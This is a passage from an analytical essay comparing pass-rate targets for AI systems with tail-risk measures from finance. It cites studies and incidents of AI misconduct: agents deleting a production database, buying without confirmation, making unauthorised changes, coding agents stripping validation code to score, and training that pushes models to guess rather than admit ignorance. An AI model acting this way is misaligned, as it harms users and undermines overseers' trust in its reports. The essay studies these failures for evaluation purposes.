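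A separate state rule covers some of the worst possibilities. Legion's AI must hand the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy. The rule applies whatever the agreement rate, but it only helps when the AI recognises the danger.

Neither of Doctronic's figures, 91 and 97 percent, would meet Legion's first threshold. The two systems handle different drugs, so this doesn't show that Doctronic's is less safe. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck from the State of Utah, reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. If clinicians disagree as much about psychiatric prescriptions, a human physician in the AI's place would probably also fail Legion's test. Agreement rates depend partly on how much physicians vary, so a system may miss a threshold near 100 percent over matters of taste.

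A single agreement rate could also improve while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses ten harmless renewals, and its developer adjusts it to approve more. If the change removes all ten refusals but makes the AI approve one dangerous renewal, the number of disagreements falls from ten to one. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more medications where it had been too cautious. Utah's agreement with Doctronic gives some protection because it requires the company to report separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals.

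### Deciding what counts as a failure

The same system behaviour can produce very different pass rates, depending on how success is defined. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI chose the same treatment plan as the clinician in 99.2 percent of cases. Its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of them. A buyer who required 99 percent agreement would accept the system if it were judged on treatment plans, but not if it were judged on diagnoses.

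*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured a similar effect in language models. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a set of tests for unsafe behaviour, and covered 18 categories of risk with five prompts each. Safety tests usually run a prompt one to three times, but Broadwater ran each prompt 100 times at the least random setting, which gave 9,000 responses per model. Another AI model then classified every response as safe, harmful, a failure to refuse, or gibberish.

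| Responses that count as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma's rate relative to GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 times |
| Harmful, or a failure to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 times |
| Harmful, a failure to refuse, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 times |

Under the broadest definition of failure, more than three-quarters of GPT-OSS's failures are gibberish, which is useless but seldom dangerous. The gap between the models is smallest under this definition, although Gemma gives harmful answers about four times as often as GPT-OSS. These are small, older models, so their rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The prompts also test for unsafe behaviour, so the models would presumably fail much less often in ordinary use.

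Repeating the prompts revealed failures that a short test missed. With three runs per prompt, the four models in the study scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is best. With more runs, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts. Failure rates also varied widely between categories of risk. A single average may therefore be a poor guide to any user's experience, since a user whose questions fall into a high-failure category will see many more failures than average.

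### Volume and the unit of counting

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the number of incidents. At Gemma's strictest rate of 5.4 percent, 100,000 requests like those in the test would produce about 5,400 harmful answers. A system with a 99.5 percent pass rate fails far less often but, like systems A and B in the first section, still fails about 5,000 times in a million tasks.

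The chance of getting through a long series of tasks without any failure falls quickly. If tasks fail independently of one another, the probability that 1,000 in a row succeed is

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7 percent. Someone who gives an agent three tasks a day will reach 1,000 in less than a year and will almost certainly see a failure by then.

The contract or regulation also has to define what counts as a task. An agent may carry out a job in 100 steps, such as opening a file, changing a record and sending a message. If one failed step ruins the job and the steps fail independently, a 99.5 percent pass rate for each step means that only about 61 percent of jobs succeed. To complete 99.5 percent of jobs, the agent would need to get 99.995 percent of steps right. A supplier and a buyer could therefore agree to "99.5 percent" while one expects 39 failed jobs in 100 and the other expects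 one in 200.

### Faults that copies share

These calculations assume that failures are independent. This is often unrealistic for copies of one model, because a single fault can affect all of them at once. Broadwater treats independence as a working approximation and warns that correlated responses would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

Suppose a business gives 1,000 tasks a day to system A from the first section, whose failures cost $100 each. If the failures are independent, about five tasks fail on a typical day and the business loses about $500. The probability of 20 or more failures in a day is then less than one in a million.

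Now suppose all the failures come from a shared fault that occurs on one day in 200 and makes every task fail that day. The pass rate is still 99.5 percent and the average daily loss is still $500, but the business loses nothing on 199 days and $100,000 on the other. No single failure costs more than $100, so even a strict limit on the harm from each task would not prevent the $100,000 loss. A company with $50,000 in reserve could easily absorb the independent failures, but the shared fault might bankrupt it.

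A small amount of correlation is enough to matter at high volume. If any two tasks have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of failures in *n* tasks is

√( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*] ),

where *p* is the failure rate. For a million tasks and a failure rate of 0.5 percent, this is about 71 when *ρ* is zero, so the total will usually be close to 5,000. With a *ρ* of just 0.001, it rises to about 2,230, roughly the same as in the example of the shared fault. Totals of 3,000 or 7,000 would then be unremarkable.

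A fault can also be tied to one kind of request. An agent that fails on every request of one type, and on nothing else, has a pass rate of 99.5 percent if those requests make up 0.5 percent of its work. The customers who send those requests never have one succeed. If a new customer raises the share of these requests to 5 percent, the pass rate drops to 95 percent even though the agent hasn't changed. Chatrath and colleagues therefore limit their qualification to the population of cases that the sample represents and to the exact version of the system tested. A material change to the agent or to its work requires a new test.

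## Whether the failures that remain are the severe ones

An option seller who uses quantile hedging does not cover the obligations that are most expensive to cover, which are often the largest. A company with a target pass rate also leaves some failures uncorrected, and these can be the worst ones, as in the following example of a hypothetical agent.

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 tasks, of which 9,000 are routine and 1,000 are high-stakes. It fails on 1 percent of each kind, so it has 90 routine failures and 10 high-stakes failures, and its pass rate is 99 percent. A routine failure costs $10 and a high-stakes failure costs $100,000. The company can tell the two kinds of task apart in advance. Human reviewers catch every failure in the tasks they check, and charge $1 for a routine task and $5 for a high-stakes one.

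A buyer now requires a pass rate of 99.5 percent, so the company has to remove 50 of the 100 failures. Finding a failure costs $100 on average among the routine tasks and $500 among the high-stakes tasks. The cheapest policy is therefore to review 5,000 routine tasks and no high-stakes ones.

| Tasks reviewed | Cost of review | Pass rate | Failures left | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 99.0% | 90 routine, 10 high-stakes | $1,000,900 |
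| 1,000 high-stakes | $5,000 | 99.1% | 90 routine | $900 |
| 5,000 routine | $5,000 | 99.5% | 40 routine, 10 high-stakes | $1,000,400 |
| 1,000 high-stakes, 4,000 routine | $9,000 | 99.5% | 50 routine | $500 |
| 9,000 routine | $9,000 | 99.9% | 10 high-stakes | $1,000,000 |

For another $4,000, the company could reach the same pass rate and avoid $999,900 of losses, but it has no reason to under this criterion. Raising the target to 99.9 percent doesn't help much, because the company would spend $9,000 reviewing every routine task and still leave all ten high-stakes failures. Reviewing only the high-stakes tasks would have the lowest total cost, counting both reviews and losses, but the buyer would reject this policy because its pass rate is 99.1 percent.

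Whether the target increases losses depends on what the company reviewed before. If it reviewed nothing, the target reduces its losses by $500. If it already spent $5,000 on reviewing the high-stakes tasks and moves that money to routine ones, its losses rise from $900 to $1,000,400. In the second case, the company resembles Basak and Shapiro's investor, who insures against moderately bad outcomes by accepting larger losses in the worst ones. Even reviewing 5,000 tasks picked at random would do better than the cheapest policy, because it would catch about half of the high-stakes failures at a cost of about $7,000.

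### When the cheapest policy neglects severe cases

For any group of tasks, let *p* be the failure rate, *d* the share of failures that a review catches, *k* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from a failure. Each dollar spent on reviewing the group removes, on average,

*p* × *d* ÷ *k* failures and *p* × *d* × *L* ÷ *k* dollars of loss.

A company that wants to reach a pass rate as cheaply as possible starts with the group that has the highest *p* × *d* ÷ *k*, then moves to the next until it meets the target. It neglects the high-stakes tasks if

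*p*ₕ × *d*ₕ ÷ *k*ₕ < *p*ᵣ × *d*ᵣ ÷ *k*ᵣ,

where h stands for high-stakes and r for routine, and if reviewing routine tasks is enough to reach the target. The loss *L* doesn't appear in this condition. Severe cases go unreviewed when they cost more to check, when reviewers are worse at spotting the failures in them, or when the agent fails on them less often.

In the example, reviewers catch every failure, so the high-stakes tasks are reviewed first only if reviewing one costs less than $1 or if the agent fails on more than 5 percent of them. The next table changes these two numbers and keeps the target at 99.5 percent.

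| High-stakes failure rate | Cost of a high-stakes review | Cheapest policy reviews high-stakes tasks | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.00 | No | $1,000,400 |
| 1% | $0.50 | Yes, all of them | $500 |
| 6% | $5.00 | Yes, all of them | $500 |
| 0.2% | $1.00 | No | $200,480 |

In the last row, the agent is five times as careful with high-stakes tasks as with routine ones. A responsible developer would aim for this, but it also makes the remaining high-stakes failures rarer, so finding them takes more testing. The policy that requires the least effort leaves both of these high-stakes failures unfixed.

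The analogy with finance also weakens here. A larger obligation costs more to hedge, other things being equal, but the cost of a review need not rise with the harm it prevents. A clerk can check a $100,000 refund about as quickly as a $10 one. Whether a pass-rate target leaves the severe failures in place therefore has to be determined for each system, and READY can't settle it because it assumes that every review costs the same.

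Incidents that Rabanser and colleagues describe suggest that the effort needed to catch a severe failure varies a great deal. A company could stop Replit's assistant from deleting a production database by withholding permission to delete, which takes almost no effort per task. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a required confirmation step at checkout would also have taken little effort.

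Air Canada's chatbot is a harder case. It told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and it refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay him damages. The answer looked like any other, so a reviewer could have caught the error only by checking many routine replies against the fare rules. Rabanser and colleagues don't connect any of these incidents to a target pass rate.

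### Similar accuracy, different errors

A pass rate would be a reasonable stand-in for severity if systems that fail equally often also failed equally badly. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 21 open-weight language models with 10,000 factual questions. An AI model wrote the questions, which cover eight subjects and five levels of difficulty. Some are meant to provoke invented answers, so the models got between half and two-thirds of all the questions wrong.

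Each answer receives a severity score from 0 to 4, in steps of half a point. A correct answer scores 0. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an answer built around a false central claim scores 3. An answer that is largely invented, such as an account of a court case that never happened, scores 4. Two AI judges score every answer, and neither may be the model under test. If their scores are within one point of each other, Wang takes the average. Otherwise a third judge scores the answer and Wang takes the median.

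To describe how quickly errors become rarer as they get more severe, Wang borrows a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *b* × *m*,

where *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*. If *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. If *b* is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so severe errors make up a larger share of the total.

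Models with similar accuracy often differ on this measure. In 31 of the 210 pairs of models, the error rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, but the 95 percent confidence intervals for *b* don't overlap. With scores based on human ratings, there are 85 such pairs.

The slope *b* is a poor guide to how many severe errors a model makes, though. The table counts errors that score 3 or more in a subset of 4,000 questions.

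| Model | Error rate | Slope *b* | Severe errors per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 0.98 | 62,742 |
| Mistral-Medium-3 | 58.9% | 0.91 | 7,574 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.66 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.12 | 4,260 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.05 | 3,252 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.3% | 1.12 | 3,012 |

Wang's main example of two models with equal accuracy and different slopes is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, but the two make severe errors at the same rate. In the full set of 10,000 questions, Wang fits DeepSeek's slope to errors of 0.5 and above and Ministral's to errors of 2.5 and above, so the slopes describe different parts of the scale. Someone deciding whether to release a system would learn more from the counts of severe errors, which are points on the system's exceedance curve, than from the slope.

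The rate of severe errors varies about 20-fold across the 21 models, from 3,012 to 62,742 per million. Gemma-3-4B has the highest rate, although it answers more questions correctly than any other model in the table. On the full set, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B both get about 56 percent of the questions wrong, but Gemma makes 371 severe errors and Mistral makes 41. Wang also finds 58 pairs of models with similar accuracy but statistically significant differences in the number of severe errors.

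Part of the 20-fold spread may come from the scoring. For several small models, the second judge often failed to return a score, and these gaps were not random. Only 95 of the 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini have two scores. A single judge's score is more likely to be extreme than an average of two, which could inflate the number of severe errors. Without the six models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, the spread shrinks to about threefold, from 3,012 to 9,524 per million. Some of the remaining spread is probably real. Mistral-Medium-3 has more than twice the severe error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B at almost the same accuracy, but this comparison rests on about 30 severe errors for Mistral-Medium-3 and 13 for Qwen3-Next-80B. None of the models is a leading commercial system, and Wang makes no claims about such systems.

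Severe errors also differ from mild ones in kind. Three human raters classified a sample of errors and found that 71 percent of the mildest were failures to recall a fact, while none were inventions. Among errors that scored 2 or more, 14 percent were failures to recall a fact and 39 percent were inventions. A developer who improved only the model's recall could raise its pass rate considerably and leave most of the severe errors in place.

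A developer also can't safely infer the number of severe errors from the mild ones. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for 4 of the 21 models and too low for the other 17.

### Agents that change things

An agent can cause a loss directly, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent serves airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. They left out 24 tasks that earlier researchers had found to be faulty and ran each of the remaining 26 five times. They then used GPT-4o to check the record of every run for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity.

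Their *compliance* metric is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. Their *harm severity* metric covers only the tasks with a violation. Each of those tasks gets the weight of its worst violation, and the metric is one minus the average weight, so a higher figure means milder violations. The safety score described in the first section combines the two metrics.

The newest models broke rules far less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and serious ones were rare.

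On this benchmark, success rates and safety improved together between early 2024 and mid-2026. That counts against a general rule that higher pass rates come with worse failures. It doesn't show what happens when a developer optimises for the pass rate alone, because Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers were also deliberately training for safety. Each model also had only 130 runs, and a serious violation that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has an 88 percent chance of not appearing in that many. As the first section explained, rare catastrophes are also why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average.

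The success rate on τ-bench depends only on whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that skips the identity check but changes the booking correctly still passes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a similar problem in office work, using 11 models and 201 tasks. The agents met the user's goal in 89.2 percent of runs, but in 12.8 percent of those runs they also changed something the user had not authorised. In many of these cases, the instructions were ambiguous and the agent went ahead without asking. On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, the figure was 4.1 percent.

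These results undermine the assumption that a passed task has zero loss. Even the 4.1 percent rate for clear instructions is about eight times the 0.5 percent failure rate that a 99.5 percent target allows. Not all of these changes do serious harm, but if the definition of success ignores them, a company that reviews only to raise its pass rate has no reason to look for any of them.

Failures by coding agents can also differ in severity even when they get the same score. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) asked agents to make software run faster and sorted the 982 attempts that scored zero. In 48.7 percent of them, the agent's changes were correct but didn't speed anything up, which wastes time but does little other harm. In others, the agent gained speed by removing code that validates data or records what the software does. A company that installed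 the resulting software might not notice the damage for some time. Correct changes that brought no speedup made up 67.6 percent of the failures of the model GLM, while Qwen and DeepSeek were more likely to remove validation or record-keeping code.

### The difficulty of scoring severity

Each failure can be scored by severity, but the scores can be unreliable. In *ERRORQUAKE*, the AI judges agree only moderately. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, a single judge's score reaches 0.37 and the average of two reaches 0.55. The average of three human experts reaches 0.85, so more reliable scoring is possible.

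The AI judges also tend to score errors as more severe than they are. Wang had a person check 340 answers scored 2, and in about a third of cases the right score was 0 or 0.5. The judges often penalized correct answers for being wordy or full of caveats. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges found every answer that a human considered severe, but the human agreed with only 22 percent of the judges' scores of 3 or higher. The true rates of severe errors may therefore be several times lower than those in the table. A company that used such a judge to block releases would reject some systems because they write long answers.

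The design of a scale can also change the results. When Wang merged the nine levels of severity into seven, the new ranking of models by slope correlated at only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the correlation fell to 0.16. Wang also reports that larger models have heavier tails, meaning that severe errors make up more of their upper range. This holds when an algorithm chooses where on the scale the fit begins, but starting the fit at 1.5 for every model changes the correlation between size and slope from −0.56 to +0.84, making larger models look better instead of worse.

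*ERRORQUAKE* also scores an answer by how false it is, not by how much harm it does. An invented book scores 4 even if the reader only loses a few minutes looking for it, while an otherwise accurate answer with one wrong drug dose could score 2 even though the error could kill someone.

For agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of a failure by how many people it could affect, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem before it did harm. It describes its ratings as illustrative, unvalidated judgements. A company that used the last criterion to plan its reviews would count detection twice, because the chance of detecting a failure is already part of *d* in the formula above.

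Simpler severity rules miss important differences. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) assigns a severity to each software tool and gives every run the severity of the most dangerous change the agent made. It acknowledges that this ignores how many records the agent changed. Deleting one customer's record therefore gets the same severity as deleting a million with the same tool.

Even when everybody agrees on which failures are worse, somebody has to decide how much worse. In the 10,000-task example, suppose that every failure breaks a rule, that routine failures get Rabanser and colleagues' lowest weight of 0.25, and that high-stakes failures get their highest weight of 1. Reviewing all the high-stakes tasks and 4,000 routine ones leaves 50 routine failures and produces a safety score of 0.99875. Reviewing all the routine tasks leaves ten high-stakes failures and produces a score of 0.999.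 The two policies cost the same, but the second scores higher even though its failures lose $1,000,000 instead of $500. A high-stakes failure loses 10,000 times as much money as a routine one, and the score would rank the policies correctly only if it gave that failure more than five times the weight.

The boundaries between categories are another arbitrary choice. GPT-4o scores each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. But Rabanser and colleagues count scores in this range as medium, with a weight of 0.5. They acknowledge that their metrics involve subjective choices and that an AI judge has its own reliability problems.

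### Training a system to pass

In the review example, the agent stays the same and only the choice of tasks that people check changes. Developers can also train a model to pass more often, which could change the failures themselves.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this might make them worse. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero. A model that wants the best score (or one that training pushes towards it) should therefore always guess. With a penalty of *c* points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only if

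*q* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, a model would benefit from answering only when it was more than 90 percent confident. Under a plain pass rate, the penalty *c* is zero, so a confident false answer scores the same as an honest refusal.

According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page with the same title as the paper, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions in a factual test correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 percent. On the same test, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined 52 percent. So o4-mini had a slightly higher pass rate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that training for accuracy caused o4-mini's errors.

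An experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, comes closer to showing cause and effect. They trained four small language models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Before and after the training, they also gave the models problems that were unsolvable because key information was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After the training, the models were better at mathematics but more likely to invent an answer when there was none. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replied "I don't know" to 30 percent of unanswerable word problems before the training and only 8 percent afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

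Training of this kind may also make failures harder to catch. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness alone. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, including on wrong answers, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A policy like READY's, which sends low-confidence cases to a reviewer, would have trouble picking out likely failures if the model were almost equally confident in every answer. By the earlier formula, the company would have to review many more tasks to find each failure, severe or not.

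None of this is direct evidence that optimising a pass rate makes the remaining failures more severe. No study appears to have optimised an agent for a target pass rate and measured the harm from its failures before and after. Shi and colleagues counted refusals, not harm, and the pass rate they trained for did not include the unanswerable problems. Wang lists a shift towards rarer and more severe failures as a possible misuse of *ERRORQUAKE*, but doesn't report any case of it. The argument that a pass-rate target can concentrate failures in severe cases rests on the arithmetic of review costs and the incentive to guess, and both depend on the system.

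Shi and colleagues largely undid the damage while keeping pass-or-fail scoring. They replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 90 to 85 percent. It also refused 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9 percent, although all the added problems were mathematical. The smallest of the four models barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of its training. A pass-or-fail criterion can therefore discourage a particular kind of severe failure, but only if the developer has anticipated that failure and included enough cases that test for it.

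## Expected shortfall: limiting the average loss in the worst cases

Shi and colleagues could discourage invented answers because they knew in advance which failure they wanted to prevent. A limit on expected shortfall covers anything with an assigned loss, so it doesn't require a list of bad failures. Among the worst cases, a failure with 10,000 times the loss of another counts 10,000 times as much toward the average.

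At level *α*, the measure averages the losses in the worst 1 − *α* of cases. Here *α* is a level such as 0.995, not the tolerated probability it stood for in the first section. At the 99.5 percent level, the worst cases of systems A and B are simply their failures, so the expected shortfall is $100 for A and, for B,

0.98 × $100 + 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,098.

A buyer with a limit of $1,000 would accept A and reject B. To meet the limit without changing how often B fails, its developer would have to cut the million-dollar failures from 100 to four per million tasks.

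At other levels, the worst cases include some successes or leave out some failures. The worst 1 percent of tasks includes every failure and an equal number of successes, so at the 99 percent level expected shortfall halves, to $50 for A and $10,049 for B. At the 99.9 percent level, a tenth of B's worst tasks cost $1,000,000 each, and its expected shortfall is $100,090. Sarykalin and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of averaging only the losses above the value at risk, which for A at the 99 percent level gives $100 instead of $50.

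### A formula that planners can optimise

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev introduced the name "conditional value at risk", and in 2000 they published a formula that makes the measure practical to work with. The expected shortfall of a loss *L* is the lowest value of

*c* + E[ max(*L* − *c*, 0) ] ÷ (1 − *α*)

over all amounts *c*, where E stands for the average over all cases. One can think of *c* as a reserve. The formula charges the whole reserve, plus the average loss in excess of it multiplied by 200 (at the 99.5 percent level). For B, a reserve of zero gives 200 × $100.49, or $20,098. A reserve of $100 gives the same total and a reserve of $1,000 gives $20,980, so the minimum is $20,098.

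This formula lets a planner choose the reserve and the safeguards in one calculation. If the loss is a convex function of the decision, so is the expected shortfall, and a computer can find the best decision without getting stuck at a local optimum. Value at risk lacks this property. Sarykalin and colleagues optimised a portfolio both ways, and the largest loss was about 20 percent greater when they minimised value at risk than when they minimised expected shortfall.

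The choice of criterion matters much more in the previous section's example of 10,000 tasks, where routine failures cost $10 and high-stakes failures cost $100,000. The worst 0.5 percent of cases in that example are the worst 50 tasks.

| Tasks reviewed | Cost of review | Pass rate | Expected shortfall at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 99.0% | $20,008 |
| 5,000 routine | $5,000 | 99.5% | $20,008 |
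| 9,000 routine | $9,000 | 99.9% | $20,000 |
| 1,000 high-stakes | $5,000 | 99.1% | $10 |
| 1,000 high-stakes, 4,000 routine | $9,000 | 99.5% | $10 |

Reviewing 5,000 routine tasks raises the pass rate to its target but does not change the expected shortfall. To meet a $100 limit on expected shortfall, the company would have to review nearly all the high-stakes tasks, which costs just under $5,000. This policy had the lowest total cost in the previous section, but a buyer with a 99.5 percent target would have rejected it.

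A limit on expected shortfall does little to limit frequent, mild failures, though. A system that fails on 10 percent of tasks at $100 each has the same expected shortfall as A, which fails on 0.5 percent, because the measure ignores everything outside the worst 0.5 percent. Customers would notice the difference. A buyer who cares about both the frequency and the severity of failures could keep the pass rate and add the limit. For any system that meets a 99.5 percent pass rate, all the losses fall within the worst 0.5 percent, so its expected shortfall at that level is 200 times its average loss per task, and the added limit is a limit on average loss.

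### Combining systems

In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath listed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. If one system's losses are never smaller than another's, its measured risk should not be smaller. Adding a certain loss of $100 should add $100 to the risk, and doubling every loss should double it. The risk of two things together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Expected shortfall has all four properties, but value at risk lacks the last.

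Suppose a job needs one task from a system that books travel and one from a system that pays invoices. Each system fails 0.4 percent of the time, independently of the other, and each failure costs $1,000. Both meet a 99.5 percent target. The probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.996² ≈ 0.008,

so about 0.8 percent of jobs include a failure and the combination misses the target. At the 99.5 percent level, value at risk is zero for each system and $1,000 for the pair. The expected shortfall is $800 for each system and about $1,003 for the pair, well below the sum of $1,600.

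A supplier can get around a pass rate by splitting a product. A product that fails on 0.8 percent of jobs doesn't qualify, but the supplier could split it into two products that each fail on 0.4 percent, and both would qualify. The customer's risk would be the same. Splitting a product can't reduce the total expected shortfall, because the expected shortfalls of the parts always add up to at least that of the whole.

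The same property holds when failures are correlated, which helps with faults that copies of a model share. In the earlier example, a business gives 1,000 tasks a day to system A. The expected shortfall per task is $100, so the expected shortfall for a whole day can't exceed 1,000 × $100, or $100,000, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the average loss on the worst 0.5 percent of days is only about $1,260. If they all come from a shared fault that occurs one day in 200, it is exactly $100,000. A pass rate for single tasks gives no such ceiling. The ceiling is loose, however, so a company with $50,000 in reserve would still need to set its limit on the day's loss rather than the loss per task.

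Föllmer and Leukert suggest in *Efficient Hedging* that an individual investor might reasonably keep only some of the requirements for a coherent measure. For the company with $50,000 in reserve, a loss of $100,000 is much more than twice as bad as a loss of $50,000, because it ends the business. A coherent measure can't reflect this, because it always doubles when the losses double.

### Hedging with a loss function

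*Efficient Hedging* appeared in 2000, a year after the paper on quantile hedging, and replaces the all-or-nothing score with a function *l* that grows with the shortfall. With a given amount of capital, the seller of an obligation *H* looks for the hedge, with final value *V*, that minimises

E[ *l*( max(*H* − *V*, 0) ) ].

Föllmer and Leukert show that the seller could instead set a limit on this quantity and minimise the capital. In the simplest case, *l*(*x*) = *x*, the seller minimises the mean shortfall.

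A dollar of cover in some outcome costs the pricing probability of that outcome and reduces the mean shortfall by its real probability. The seller therefore covers outcomes in order of

pricing probability ÷ real probability,

lowest first. Quantile hedging multiplies this ratio by the payout, which pushes large obligations towards the outcomes that the seller drops. With the mean shortfall as the objective, the payout cancels out, since covering a large obligation costs more but also removes more shortfall.

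The call option from the section on quantile hedging shows how much this can change. The 99.5 percent hedge cost 0.761 and paid nothing if the share ended above about 3,448. The share price in that example tends to rise, so high final prices have the lowest ratio. A seller who spends the same 0.761 on minimising the mean shortfall covers the obligation in full when the share ends above 15.19. The obligation begins at 0.5, and the seller covers none of it when the share ends between 0.5 and 15.19. The table compares this hedge with the original and two others at the same cost. The figures are calculated from Föllmer and Leukert's model.

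| What the seller does with 0.761 | Chance of no shortfall | Largest shortfall | Mean shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the chance of no shortfall | 99.5% | No limit | 107.0 |
| Minimises the mean shortfall | 60.8% | 14.7 | 1.33 |
| Minimises the mean shortfall with a cap of 10 | 60.0% | 10.0 | 1.34 |
| Minimises the largest shortfall | 41.3% | 4.8 | 1.87 |

The mean shortfall drops by a factor of about 80, and the average shortfall in the worst 0.5 percent of cases drops from about 21,400 to about 14. But this hedge requires the seller to find extra money 39 percent of the time, so a buyer who compared success rates would call it a failure.

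With the milder parameters from the same section (a volatility of 30 percent and a drift of 5 percent over one year), both the improvement and the sacrifice are smaller. The capital for a 99.5 percent hedge now gives an 89 percent chance of no shortfall. The shortfall never exceeds 0.085, whereas the original hedge falls short by at least 1.18 when it fails. However, the mean shortfall only drops from 0.0070 to 0.0044.

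Minimising the mean shortfall protects against the largest obligations for this call option because high share prices happen to be the cheap outcomes to cover, but it doesn't always do so. In the four-outcome example from the section on quantile hedging, outcome 4 has a 1 percent chance and a payout of 100. Its ratio of 2 is the highest of the four, so a seller with a capital of 5 who minimises the mean shortfall leaves it completely uncovered, just as a quantile hedger would. The mean shortfall is only 1, but the shortfall in outcome 4 is 100. A limit on expected shortfall at the 99 percent level would expose this, because outcome 4 makes up the entire worst 1 percent.

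The seller can also penalise large shortfalls more than proportionally. Föllmer and Leukert study the functions *l*(*x*) = *x*^*p*, where a higher *p* means a stronger aversion to large losses. With *p* = 2 and the same capital of 5, the seller in the four-outcome example would accept shortfalls of about 4.4, 4.9 and 8.9 in outcomes 2, 3 and 4. The largest shortfall drops from 100 to 8.9, while the chance of some shortfall rises from 1 to 40 percent and the mean shortfall nearly doubles. As *p* grows without limit, the seller ends up minimising the largest shortfall, as in the last row of the table.

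When *p* is below 1, each extra dollar of shortfall counts for less than the one before, and as *p* approaches zero the best hedge becomes the quantile hedge. In the call option example, the two are already identical for any *p* up to 0.5. At *p* = 0.5, a seller scores shortfalls by their square roots, so a shortfall of 10,000 counts as 100 times worse than a shortfall of 1, yet the seller buys the same protection as someone who ignores severity. So a criterion that gives worse failures higher scores may still lead to the same choice as one that ignores severity, if the scores rise too slowly.

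Barski objects that a trader who limits any of these averages still can't control the shortfall in a particular outcome, and may go bankrupt even with the hedge that has the lowest average. His example for the mean shortfall is an obligation that grows without limit as the share price falls towards zero. Low prices are expensive to cover when the share tends to rise, so the trader leaves them uncovered, and the shortfall can grow without limit too.

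He proposes the same remedy as for quantile hedging, a cap on the shortfall in every outcome. The cap can be a fixed sum that the trader could afford to lose or a fraction of the obligation, or it can apply only in some range of share prices. In the table, a cap of 10 raises the mean shortfall only from 1.33 to 1.34. But capital of 0.761 is too little to guarantee any cap below about 4.8. A trader who could survive a loss of only 3 would need more capital, whatever average the trader chose to minimise.

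### What bank and insurance regulators chose

Banks must hold capital against losses on the securities they trade. From the 1990s, the Basel Committee's rules based this capital on value at risk at the 99 percent level. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee concluded that value at risk did not measure the size of losses in the tail, and its new rules use expected shortfall at 97.5 percent. It chose the lower level because expected shortfall at 97.5 percent and value at risk at 99 percent give similar results for ordinary losses.

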